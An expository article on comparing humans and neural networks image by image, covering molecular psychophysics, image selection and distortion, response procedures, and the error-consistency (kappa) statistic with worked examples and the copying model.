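# Inferring visual features from where humans and neural networks agree or disagree on images

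## What the comparison is and what it is meant to reveal

Vision researchers give the same images to people and to neural networks, record which images each labels correctly, and use the agreements and disagreements to infer which properties of an image each relies on. A neural network here is a computer program that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a label for the object shown. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune by running the network on example images and changing the numbers slightly until the labels are right. Vision scientists use the comparison to study whether a network can serve as a model of human sight, and engineers use it to study why a network that scores well on one set of photographs fails on another.

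Accuracy, the share of images that a system labels correctly, does not show which visual features the system uses. Suppose a person and a network each label the same 100 images and each get 75 right. They may mislabel the same 25 images, or their errors may not overlap at all, in which case exactly one of them is right on 50 images. If the person fails mostly on close-ups of fur with no outline in view, and the network mostly on plain black silhouettes, a reasonable guess is that the person relies on outline and the network on texture.

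Ordinary photographs make the problem worse because they carry the same information several times over. A photographed elephant has an elephant's outline and wrinkled grey skin, and often dry grass behind it. A system that relied on any one of these would usually get the label right. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, illustrate the general point with the borrowed example of a digital watch, which predicts very well what an analogue watch will show although the two share no operating principles. They add that chess computers match or beat the best human players while playing in a measurably different style.

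*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) points out that researchers can read every parameter of a network and every pixel of its training images and still struggle to explain what it does, and that some popular ways of visualising a network's inner workings have turned out to be misleading. Brains are no easier to interpret. Comparing answers requires only the images and the responses, so it works for a person and a network, two people, or two networks.

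### Features, strategies and decision rules

A visual feature is a property of an image that a system can use to decide what the image shows, such as outline, surface texture or colour. Bands of spatial detail are also features. One band is the coarse forms that remain when a picture is blurred, and another is the fine detail that blurring removes. The comparison is meant to find out which of the available features a given system uses.

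A strategy is the way a system gets from image to answer, including which features it uses. A decision rule is only the mapping from images to answers. Geirhos and colleagues, who use "strategy" and "algorithm" to mean the same thing, explain the difference with two standard programs for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and then merges the sorted halves. Both produce the same sorted list from any input, so they are different strategies with the same decision rule, and nobody who saw only the sorted lists could tell which program had run. A program that shuffles the list at random usually produces a different order, which shows that it does not work like the other two.

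Two systems that use the same strategy on images should therefore make similar errors, though similar errors do not prove that the strategy is the same. Different errors also do not show where two strategies diverge. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Beyond accuracy*, complained that the paper never discussed what "strategy" could refer to. The reviewer suggested that people and networks might proceed in much the same way and differ only in how they first represent colour, so that each has trouble with different images. By the definition above, they would still have different strategies, even though they differed only in one early step.

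Researchers test whether a system uses a feature with psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how the physical properties of a stimulus affect what a person perceives. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which recommends neuroscience methods for studying networks, describes a typical experiment in which someone sits in a dark room, looks at simple grey lines or dots on a screen, and responds on perceiving a particular one. Such simple stimuli help the experimenter isolate one ability at a time. A psychophysical test of a visual feature similarly varies one image property under controlled conditions and measures how an observer's answers change.

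Klein and colleagues, for example, blurred photographs of eight kinds of object, including boats, bears and birds. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the coarse shape. People who saw each picture for about a quarter of a second named 94.65% of the untouched photographs correctly and 87.01% of the blurred ones. The most modern group of networks tested got at least 98.2% of the sharp photographs right, but only 82.6% of the blurred ones. The networks' larger drop suggests that they rely more on fine detail than people do, but the size of the gap means little because the experimenters set the blur just strong enough to push those networks below 90%. Networks trained on sharp pictures may also do worse on blurred ones because their training included few like them, whereas people see blurred things every day.

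### Molecular psychophysics

The practice of comparing observers one answer at a time comes from research on hearing. In 1964 the psychologist David Green published a paper on how consistent listeners are when they judge whether a faint sound is present. Psychophysicists mostly ran hundreds of trials and reported the percentage of correct responses. Green argued that they should instead try to predict a person's response to each stimulus. He called this "molecular psychophysics", in contrast to the "molar" kind, which pools trials. Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet (2025), in *FastACI*, quote his forecast that it "seems as inevitable as the development of more quantitative theories of sensory functions". According to Geirhos and colleagues, he also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to judge models of perception once they became more advanced.

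Less than a decade later, Ahumada and Lovell carried out the first experiments of this kind, which Osses and colleagues describe. Listeners had to detect a pure tone in white noise, a hiss whose energy fluctuates at random. The hiss was different on every trial, so some trials happened to contain extra energy near the pitch of the tone and others had it elsewhere. The experimenters used multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to an outcome, to relate the noise on each trial to the listener's answer. Energy at the tone's frequency contributed most to hearing a tone, while energy at higher and lower frequencies, or immediately before the tone, made listeners less likely to report one. This suggests that the listeners were judging how far the tone stood out from the sound around it, which their percentage of correct answers could not have shown.

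Others developed the technique. Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, used trial-by-trial analysis to estimate the weight a listener gives each component of a complex sound. He also estimated the listener's variability, since a person who hears the same recording twice may answer differently. Schönfelder and Wichmann, in *Sparse regularized regression identifies behaviorally-relevant stimulus features from psychophysical data*, addressed a harder case, in which many features vary together and standard regression cannot identify which of them the listener uses. They tested their method on simulated listeners, whose rule for answering was known, and it identified the right cues. It is harder to establish whether the method works as well with real listeners, because nobody knows their rule in advance. Correlated features are also a serious problem in photographs. In the elephant example,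 the outline, skin and surroundings nearly always appear together.

The link to machine vision comes partly through Wichmann, who also co-wrote *Beyond accuracy*. Geirhos and colleagues credit a later study by Schönfelder and Wichmann as one source of their idea. The comparison became necessary once networks matched people at recognising objects. While networks were much worse, one could reasonably treat the most accurate network as the most human-like, as Klein and colleagues explain. On the standard photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used as a baseline, the networks and the two human participants all got about 96% right, so nearly all the evidence about how they differ lies in the roughly four images in a hundred that each got wrong.

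Many earlier comparisons looked at errors without comparing them image by image. Some used confusion matrices, tables that count how often an observer mistakes a cat for a dog, a dog for a bear and so on. Two observers who each mistake five cats for dogs have the same entry in such a table even if they misclassify different cats. Geirhos and colleagues instead recorded, for each image, whether both observers were right, both were wrong, or only one was right. They summarised the result in a single number, error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two observers with given accuracies would show by chance.

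### The photographs and the networks

The standard photographs come from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Its most widely used version, ImageNet-1k, is a subset of the larger ImageNet-21k and has more than a million photographs in 1,000 narrow categories, including many dog breeds. Developers train a network on one part of the collection, the training set, and check its accuracy on another part, the validation set, which is not used in training. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers drew attention to the peculiar way the labels were made. The collectors searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for a word, then asked people whether the thing it named was present in each picture that came back. A network trained on these labels learns to predict which pictures would pass that procedure, whereas a person in an experiment names what is in the picture. This difference in task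 could cause some of the disagreement between them, even if they used the same features.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter is a small grid of numbers that responds strongly to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The first layer of filters works on the pixels and each later layer works on the responses of the one before, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The filters resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, each of which covers a small part of the field of view, and the designers of early CNNs explicitly modelled them on the visual system. The CNNs that researchers most often compare with people include AlexNet, from 2012, and the later VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Experimenters can also include BagNet, a CNN that ought to differ from people because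 its design prevents it from using global features such as an object's overall outline.

A vision transformer, or ViT, splits the image into patches and uses attention to calculate how much each patch contributes to the processing of every other. Its first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the picture, whereas a CNN's early filters cover only a small neighbourhood. The design originated in language processing, and Klein and colleagues note that it lacks the structural similarity to the brain that early CNNs had.

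A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the usual example, has one network for images and another for captions, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training brings the numbers for an image close to the numbers for its own caption. The CLIP models that Klein and colleagues tested were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, a dataset hundreds of times the size of ImageNet-1k. To classify a photograph with CLIP, an experimenter compares the photograph's numbers with those for short phrases such as "An image of a dog" and picks the closest match.

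"Vision-language" describes what a network learned from, while "CNN" and "vision transformer" describe how it is built. The image half of CLIP, for example, can be either a CNN or a vision transformer. Experimenters can therefore vary one and hold the other fixed. Klein and colleagues tested two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on captions. Because the copies have the same architecture, any difference between their answers must come from their training.

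### The steps of the method

A full study goes through five steps.

1. The experimenter chooses images that each have one correct label and that are hard enough for both people and networks to get some of them wrong.
2. People and networks sort exactly the same images into the same categories, and the experimenter marks every answer right or wrong.
3. For each pair of observers, the experimenter measures how far their right and wrong answers fall on the same images, corrects for chance, and sets the agreement between a network and a person against the agreement between two people.
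4. The experimenter picks out the images that one side reliably gets right and the other reliably gets wrong, and looks for a feature that could explain the split.
5. The experimenter tests that guess on new images, either by altering the suspected feature in existing pictures or by synthesising pictures on which the systems should disagree.

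## Choosing the images and collecting the answers

### Images that produce errors

Comparing errors requires images that both people and networks sometimes get wrong. Clear photographs of common objects are now too easy. The networks that Klein and colleagues tested made hardly any errors until the photographs were distorted.

With so few errors, error consistency (κ) becomes unstable. κ is 1 when two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. If two observers are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and disagree on two, adding one image that both get wrong raises κ from 0.49 to 0.66. If they are instead both right on 49 images, both wrong on 49, and disagree on two, the same addition raises κ only from 0.96 to 0.9604.

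Images can also be too hard. An observer who cannot make out the object has to guess, and guesses match another observer's answers only by chance, whatever features either uses on clearer images. The images should vary in difficulty. If all were equally hard, a person's errors would depend on momentary fluctuations in perception, and two people with identical strategies would still fail on different images. Klein and colleagues showed each participant a few images more than once to see how much that person's answers varied.

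The usual way to get enough errors is to degrade the photographs. To make their noisy images, Klein and colleagues added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the blur, they used just enough noise to lower the networks' accuracy, so that it would affect people as little as possible. They considered adding noise to the network's internal activity instead, but that would arguably have changed the network under study.

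Klein and colleagues admit that a difference found on noisy pictures may not hold for clean ones, but they argue that a difference confined to some conditions still shows that the two systems compute differently. That is a good reason to conclude that the strategies differ, but a weaker basis for saying which features people use on ordinary photographs, because noise and blur destroy some of those features.

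### Faulty labels and familiar images

Some apparent errors come from faulty labels. Klein and colleagues re-examined the undistorted photographs that Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had shown to people in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Participants had misclassified 788 of the 3,259 photographs at least once, and at least 74 of those 788 (about 9%) had ambiguous labels. For example, if a photograph of a dog sitting in a boat is labeled "boat", a participant who answers "dog" is marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

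Badly labelled images have little effect on average agreement. Klein and colleagues removed them from the data of modelvshuman, a public benchmark of distorted images and people's answers to them, and the average κ between two people fell from 0.43 to 0.40, well within the variation between pairs. These images matter more when a researcher looks for divergent images, which one system reliably gets right and the other reliably gets wrong. Networks learn the labellers' habits, so they can give a wrong label that people don't. The photograph then looks like one that networks recognise and people do not, though it is no evidence about features.

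The remedy is to inspect the images by eye. Klein and colleagues cut an earlier list of 16 categories to eight that were easy to tell apart, looked through about 8,000 photographs and kept about 900 in each category. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) removed pictures that showed two categories at once (such as a person with a dog), had text over them, or had lost their object in cropping. Cleaning can also reveal that the remaining images are too easy. Klein and colleagues believe that errors on ambiguous photographs had hidden this in earlier experiments.

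Another risk is that the network has already trained on the test images. The 2018 photographs came from ImageNet's training set. This doesn't affect people, but a network may have learned the right answers to those photographs. To measure the effect, Klein and colleagues compared networks with one another on more than 1,000 undistorted images from the training set and a similar number from the validation set, leaving out networks that made no errors. κ averaged 0.19 on the training images and 0.33 on the validation images. For one pair, a ResNet-50 and the vision-transformer version of CLIP, it was 0.0 on the training images and 0.67 on the validation images.

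Part of the gap probably comes from accuracy, since a network that gets nearly every training image right leaves few errors to compare. Klein and colleagues think the choice of images also distorts the comparison. The pairs of networks that agreed most on the training images were not reliably the ones that agreed most on the validation images. The correlation was 0.256, which could easily have arisen by chance. On noisy and blurred images the correlation was above 0.93 and average agreement did not differ, presumably because heavy distortion makes even a familiar photograph new to the network. If κ between the same two networks changes a great deal with the source of the photographs, it reflects the photographs as much as the networks. Klein and colleagues advise experimenters to use validation images or to distort training images heavily.

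### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Testing networks on photographs they have never processed can still reveal little about how they differ. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They started from ResNet-18 and usually changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the random starting values or the order of the training images. Each network got about 69% of the images right. κ was around 0.7 whatever they changed, and changing the architecture affected it hardly more than a small source of randomness in the hardware did.

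All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the images had been equally hard and the networks' errors unrelated, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% and all wrong on almost none. Meding and colleagues then tested 11 networks chosen for their differences, including a vision transformer, CLIP and BagNet. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, which the researchers called trivial, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%, which they called impossible. The networks could differ much only on the remaining 42.5%.

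When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ between networks fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Removing these images was bound to lower κ somewhat, because nearly every pair of networks agreed on them. They reply that κ compares networks two at a time, so any two could still have agreed about the remaining images. The procedure probably exaggerates the differences between networks, but the result does suggest that much of their agreement comes from the easiest and hardest images. Distorting the images may not solve the problem either. Meding and colleagues point out that in earlier work κ between CNNs ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 on three sets of distorted images.

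An image that every person and every network gets right adds nothing to a comparison between them. An image that every network gets wrong is more useful if people recognise it, and Meding and colleagues suggest that vision scientists should look at such images first. They also tested whether people can tell which images every network gets wrong. Participants with no background in machine learning looked at pairs of images and picked the one they thought a network would find easier. They were right 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so what makes an image hard is partly the same for people and networks.

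In a follow-up experiment, eight people judged how many kinds of object each image contained, whether it had a main one, and whether the presentation was odd. The networks' mean accuracy was 0.64 on images with a clear main category and 0.37 on images without one. It was 0.61 on images with a normal presentation and 0.34 on very odd ones. If an image has no main object, any single label is arbitrary, so an error may not be informative about vision. Images of objects from strange angles are more useful for inferring visual features, since a person may recognise the object from features that the networks do not use. Neither property fully explained the pattern, and incorrect labels accounted for only a small part of the impossible images.

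### One scale for different distortions

Experimenters who degrade images have to decide how much. Each distortion has its own setting, such as the width of a blur in pixels, the range of random noise or the percentage of contrast that remains. These settings are not comparable, so a difference between results on blurred and low-contrast images may only mean that one set was harder. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put distortions on a single scale according to how much they impair people's performance.

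They used the modelvshuman data, in which four people had labelled the images in each of 65 distorted conditions. A condition is one distortion at one strength. The first step converts each person's accuracy, a, into a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

Accuracies on clear images bunch up just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out into something close to a bell curve. The second step calculates the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. In machine learning, an out-of-distribution image is one unlike those a network was trained on. People have no fixed training set, so Xu and colleagues define the term for them by how far their performance falls. The score is a standard statistic called Glass's Δ:

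Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone were 75% accurate in some condition, the logit would be 1.10 and the score would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. The score would be about −7.6 at 50% accuracy and about −17.3 at chance accuracy (1 in 16). Because the formula divides only by the standard deviation on undistorted images, large differences between people in a condition do not make it look milder.

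Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to all the scores. Two standard criteria for choosing the number of curves both favoured four, which gave them four regimes:

- Reference: undistorted or lightly distorted images.
- Near-OOD: distortions that reduce people's accuracy moderately.
- Far-OOD: stronger distortions, under which accuracy falls at different rates depending on the type.
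- Extreme-OOD: images that people cannot recognise better than by guessing, such as photographs with only 1% of their contrast left or with a blur 40 pixels wide.

Xu and colleagues discard the extreme regime, which covers 11 of the 65 conditions. If people and networks are both guessing, the overlap of their errors is not evidence of which features they use. People also disagree with one another on these images, so there is no human benchmark for networks. Xu and colleagues analyse near- and far-OOD images separately, partly because network families rank differently in similarity to people on the two sets.

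Some distortions that look very different fall at about the same point on the scale. For example, a blur five pixels wide lowers people's accuracy about as much as a particular high-pass filter, which removes coarse forms and keeps fine detail. Xu and colleagues also compared the wrong categories people chose in each condition. These mistakes were more alike within a regime than within a type of distortion, with effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.16 respectively. This supports grouping conditions by difficulty, though Xu and colleagues concede that some near-OOD conditions may look alike by chance because people made few errors in them. The far-OOD regime is also loosely defined, probably because few conditions fall in it.

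Images matched on human difficulty may still be unrecognisable to a network. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise. Geirhos and colleagues detected such failures by measuring the entropy of the answers, which is four bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally often and zero when the observer always gives the same answer. As the images got worse, people continued to use the categories about equally, while the networks favoured a few. A network that always gives the same answer is right only on images from that category, so its pattern of errors is of very little use for inferring features.

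### Recording people's answers

Participants choose from a fixed list of categories, a format psychologists call forced choice. If they could type anything, one might write "spaniel" and another "animal" for the same picture, and the experimenter would have to decide which answers counted. With a fixed list, the experimenter also knows how often random guesses would be correct, which is 6.25% of the time for 16 categories and 12.5% for eight.

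The categories are everyday objects and animals because people name things fastest at that level. Someone who sees a songbird thinks "bird" before "robin" or "animal". The 16 categories of the 2018 experiments included dog, chair, clock and truck. Klein and colleagues used eight so that people could answer faster. That also made the task easier, which they think is probably one reason people made too few errors to analyse on the undistorted photographs.

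| Study | Categories | Image on screen | Mask | Time to answer | Width of image in the visual field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | 200 ms | 200 ms | 1,500 ms | 3° |
| van Dyck and colleagues | 12 | 150 ms | 150 ms | up to 7,500 ms | 11.5° |
| Klein and colleagues | 8 | 8.3 to 267 ms | 200 ms | 800 ms, or 1,500 ms in a repeat of the two longest durations | 6° |

The image appears only briefly because most of the networks in these comparisons process an image once, from input to output, whereas a person can look again. A display of 200 ms lasts about as long as a single fixation of the eye, which leaves little time to look at another part of the image. The brain also has feedback connections, through which later stages of vision influence earlier ones. To limit their effect, the experimenter immediately replaces the image with a mask, a patch of random noise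 that interrupts further processing.

Masking does not rule out feedback. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 694 ms to answer after the image appeared. Simply pressing a highlighted button took them 367 ms, which leaves roughly 300 ms to process the image. Visual signals need about 100 ms to reach the brain area that responds selectively to images, so feedback could have operated for up to 200 ms.

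Time limits cause errors that networks, which always respond, don't make. Participants in the 2018 experiments failed to answer in time on 1.91% of trials on average, and Geirhos and colleagues counted these as wrong answers. People mislabelled only about 4% of the easiest photographs, so if they ran out of time equally often on those, nearly half of their errors would have nothing to do with vision. Klein and colleagues repeated their two longest conditions with a limit of 1,500 ms to reduce random errors. Practice also helps, and their participants spent 15 to 20 minutes learning the positions of the buttons before the experiment.

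The order of the images matters for people but not for networks. Participants tire, so if they all see the images in the same order, they will all tend to fail on the last ones. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Beyond accuracy*, call this a trivial kind of consistency and recommend a new random order for each participant. Everyone must still see the same images, and the experimenter can sort the answers back into a common order afterwards. In the 2018 experiments, each participant got a separate random selection of images. That guards against an unlucky selection when measuring accuracy, but it leaves fewer shared images on which to compare participants' errors.

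Klein and colleagues showed the sets in a fixed order, from the longest presentation time to the shortest, and from undistorted to noisy to blurred images. This gave participants time to adapt and let them know what to expect. The images within each set were shuffled, so fatigue cannot explain why two people failed on the same image in a set. Fatigue could still have affected comparisons between sets, since every participant saw the blurred images last in each block.

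### Turning a network's output into one of the same answers

A network trained on ImageNet assigns a probability to each of 1,000 narrow categories. To compare its answer with a person's, the experimenter has to convert these probabilities into the broad categories on the participant's screen. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues did this with WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. The probability of "German shepherd" therefore counts towards "dog". They ignored narrow categories that belonged to none of the 16 broad ones, so the network, like the participants, had to choose from those 16.

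They then added up the probabilities within each broad category and took the largest total as the network's answer. This favours categories with many members, such as dogs, of which ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds. Suppose "dog" covers 100 narrow categories and "knife" covers one, and a network gives each breed a probability of 0.3% and the knife 20%. Adding makes the answer "dog", with 30% against 20%, whereas averaging would make it "knife", with 20% against 0.3%.

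Later studies average the network's probabilities for the ImageNet categories within each broad category. Klein and colleagues explain that this corrects for a difference between ImageNet and the experiment in how common each broad category is. Dogs are frequent in ImageNet's training images because they fill many of its categories, and a network's probabilities reflect that, but in the experiment each broad category appears equally often. *Beyond accuracy* also uses the average and describes it as the optimal method.

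The method used to combine a network's class probabilities into broader categories can change which images it gets wrong, particularly when distortion has spread those probabilities across many classes. Many "dog" answers to badly degraded images are a warning sign. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered mostly "dog" or "bird" when the images had strong phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's components. Geirhos and colleagues found that how often each category appeared in training did not fully explain these preferences, so averaging the probabilities would probably not have removed them all.

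### Whether both had a fair chance

Even with these precautions, a person and a network may give different answers for reasons that have little to do with how they recognise objects. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem, between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

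Firestone's clearest examples come from developmental and animal psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall. But when psychologists showed them objects resting on a surface and objects floating without support, they looked longer at the floating ones, as though surprised. The infants had some grasp of gravity but poor control of their hands. Accommodating a limitation can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

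Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fair: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on people, and adapt the task to each of them. Showing people brief, masked images and giving them a short list of answers puts limits on them that resemble a network's. These experiments less often limit the network, though people and networks receive different information from the same picture. Human vision is sharp and fully coloured only near the centre of gaze, while a network receives every part of the image at the same resolution. An image 3° wide, as in the 2018 experiments, falls almost entirely within the sharp region, and a little of a 6° image falls outside it. Van Dyck and colleagues showed 11.5° images to one side of where people were looking, and called their comparison only "approximately species-fair".

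A network might recognise a bird from fine feathers near the edge of a picture, where people cannot see them clearly. The viewing conditions then prevent people from using a feature that the network uses. An experimenter can test whether this explains a difference in answers by showing people a smaller image or by removing the same detail from the network's copy. If the difference remains, it is better evidence that people and the network rely on different features.

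Small technical mismatches can have similar effects. In their first experiments in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues showed people images of 256 by 256 pixels but gave the networks only the central 224 by 224, which made objects near the edge harder for the networks. In later experiments they shrank the whole image for both. They also found that saving low-contrast images as compressed JPEGs made them harder for both networks and people, so they switched to a format that loses no detail.

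Researchers have since applied Firestone's distinction beyond vision. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites it alongside work by Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental task demands can hide a model's abilities. But researchers still have to decide which differences are incidental. Firestone notes that the distinction's exact theoretical status is still in dispute, and in a study of visual features, a limit on what the eye can resolve may be part of the explanation the researcher is looking for.

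In one case study in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show that human bias affected how researchers interpreted the results. They recommend analytic tools that do not take human vision as the reference. They also distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are merely sufficient. Contrary to earlier suggestions, they found that some visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that people do without feedback because a network performs well without it, or that a network needs feedback because people use it.

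Xu and colleagues deliberately use people as the reference for their scale, which suits a study of whether networks fail as people do but is less suitable for finding features that only networks use. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on a particular distortion consistently outperformed people on images with that distortion. Some of the images that the scale excludes as unrecognisable may therefore contain information that a network can use.

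## Measuring agreement image by image

Each observer (a person or a network) gets a 1 for every image labelled correctly and a 0 for every error. The experimenter measures agreement by comparing two observers' marks, not their labels, image by image. If a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls the same dog a truck, both get a 0.

### Error consistency

The simplest measure is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, which Geirhos and colleagues call the observed overlap. Accurate observers have a high overlap whether or not their errors have anything in common. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two observers who are each right on 95% of the images. Even if they never fail on the same image, they disagree on only 10% of the images and overlap on the other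 90%.

The experimenter therefore has to work out how much overlap chance alone would produce. Call the two accuracies p₁ and p₂, and suppose that one observer's errors have nothing to do with the other's. Both are then right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond this level, divided by the most that was possible:

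κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 to measure how much two raters agree, and researchers in psychology and medicine use it to compare people's answers to questionnaires. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong. For the two observers who are 95% accurate and never fail together, the expected overlap is 0.905 and κ is about −0.05. κ is only slightly below zero because unrelated errors would also almost never coincide at such high accuracy.

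Suppose a person and a network label the same 160 images, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 96 | 64 | 160 |

The person's accuracy is 120/160, or 0.75, and the network's is 96/160, or 0.60. Their marks match on 80 + 24 = 104 images.

observed = 104 / 160 = 0.65

expected = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

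κ = (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.22

By chance, the marks would match on 88 of the 160 images, so at most 72 more matches were possible. The pair had 16 more matches than expected by chance.

### Why unequal accuracies limit κ

A κ of 1 requires every mark to match, so it is possible only if the two observers are equally accurate. In the example, the person is right on 24 more images than the network, so their marks must differ on at least 24 images. The overlap can therefore be at most 136/160, or 0.85, and κ can be at most (0.85 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.67. In general, the overlap cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

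The limit tightens quickly as the accuracies move apart. For a person who is right on 75% of the images, it is as follows:

| Network's accuracy | Expected overlap | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons with the human-human ceiling, the κ between two people. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that earlier work computed κ for people and networks with vastly different accuracies. Two people usually have similar accuracies, and for that reason alone the κ between them can be higher than the κ between a person and a network.

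Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the highest κ that any set of answers could reach with the human participants across the whole modelvshuman benchmark. It is 0.674, and reaching it requires an accuracy of 67%. The highest possible κ falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a network cannot maximize both accuracy and κ.

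The figure of 0.674 is well above the benchmark's human-human ceiling of 0.43. This is possible because one set of answers can be closer to several people's answers than those are to one another. Suppose three people all fail on the same ten images, and each also fails on one image that the other two get right. A set of answers that is wrong only on the shared ten differs from each person's answers on one image, while any two people's answers differ on two.

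Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effect of accuracy entirely. Veli Safak proposed rescaling κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow, which would put the example a third of the way from chance to its maximum. Klein and colleagues, in their 2026 study of presentation times, doubt that a measure of similarity should ignore accuracy, since two observers with very different accuracies are less alike. That is reasonable for judging how well the network models human vision. But a difference in accuracy can make it harder to find out which features the network uses, because a network may be less accurate than a person for reasons that have little to do with features, such as a training set with few blurred pictures.

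### Perfect and near-perfect observers

If only one observer is right on every image, κ is 0. Suppose the person is perfect and the network has accuracy p < 1. Their marks match exactly when the network is right, so the observed overlap is p. The expected overlap is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is also p, so the numerator of κ is 0. κ is also 0 if only one observer is always wrong. If both are always right or both are always wrong, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

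A κ of zero is evidence that two observers use different strategies only if both make a fair number of errors and those errors depend on the images. Geirhos and colleagues write that a κ of zero implies that two observers do not use the same strategy, but this does not hold when one observer is perfect. A network could recognise objects by the same strategy as a person and always be right, while the person is wrong only when their attention lapses. Their κ would be 0.

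The formula also explains why adding one image moved κ from 0.49 to 0.66 in the earlier example of two nearly perfect observers. The two observers had matching marks on 97 of the original 99 images, so the observed overlap was 0.980. The expected overlap was 0.960. Dividing the difference by 1 − 0.960 multiplies it by about 25, so a tiny change in either overlap has a large effect on κ. Adding an image that both got wrong left the observed overlap almost unchanged but lowered the expected overlap to 0.942, which roughly doubled the difference.

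Klein and colleagues (2026) check for this problem by counting how many of one observer's marks they would have to flip to raise κ to its maximum. They flip marks in pairs, one from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, to keep accuracy the same. If the count is below ten, they treat κ as unreliable, though they admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the example of 160 images, the count is 32, because the network would have to be wrong on the 16 images that only it got right, and right on 16 of the 40 that only the person got right.

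### The copying model

A κ of 0.22 means agreement is above chance but far from complete, and it is hard to interpret more precisely. Klein, Meyen and colleagues offer a more concrete reading, in which one observer sometimes copies the other. On each image, the copier takes the other observer's mark, right or wrong, with probability p_copy. Otherwise the copier answers independently, with its own accuracy q.

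Their first proposition covers two observers who have the same accuracy. In that case

κ = p_copy

If two observers are each right on 75% of the images and κ is 0.4, their right-or-wrong marks agree as often as they would if one observer had copied 40% of the other's marks and produced the rest independently.

The second proposition covers observers whose accuracies differ. κ is then the copying probability multiplied by a mismatch factor, f:

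κ = p_copy × f

f = (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the observer who is the source of the copies, and p₂ is the copier's overall accuracy, including the copied answers. The proof for right and wrong marks is short. The marks match on every copied image, and on the other images they match as often as chance allows:

observed = p_copy + (1 − p_copy) × [p₁q + (1 − p₁)(1 − q)]

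The copier's overall accuracy is p₂ = p_copy × p₁ + (1 − p_copy) × q. Putting this into the formula for the expected overlap gives

expected = p_copy × [p₁² + (1 − p₁)²] + (1 − p_copy) × [p₁q + (1 − p₁)(1 − q)]

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

observed − expected = p_copy × [1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²]

Dividing by 1 − expected gives the second proposition. If p₁ = p₂, the numerator and denominator of f are equal, so f is 1 and the first proposition follows.

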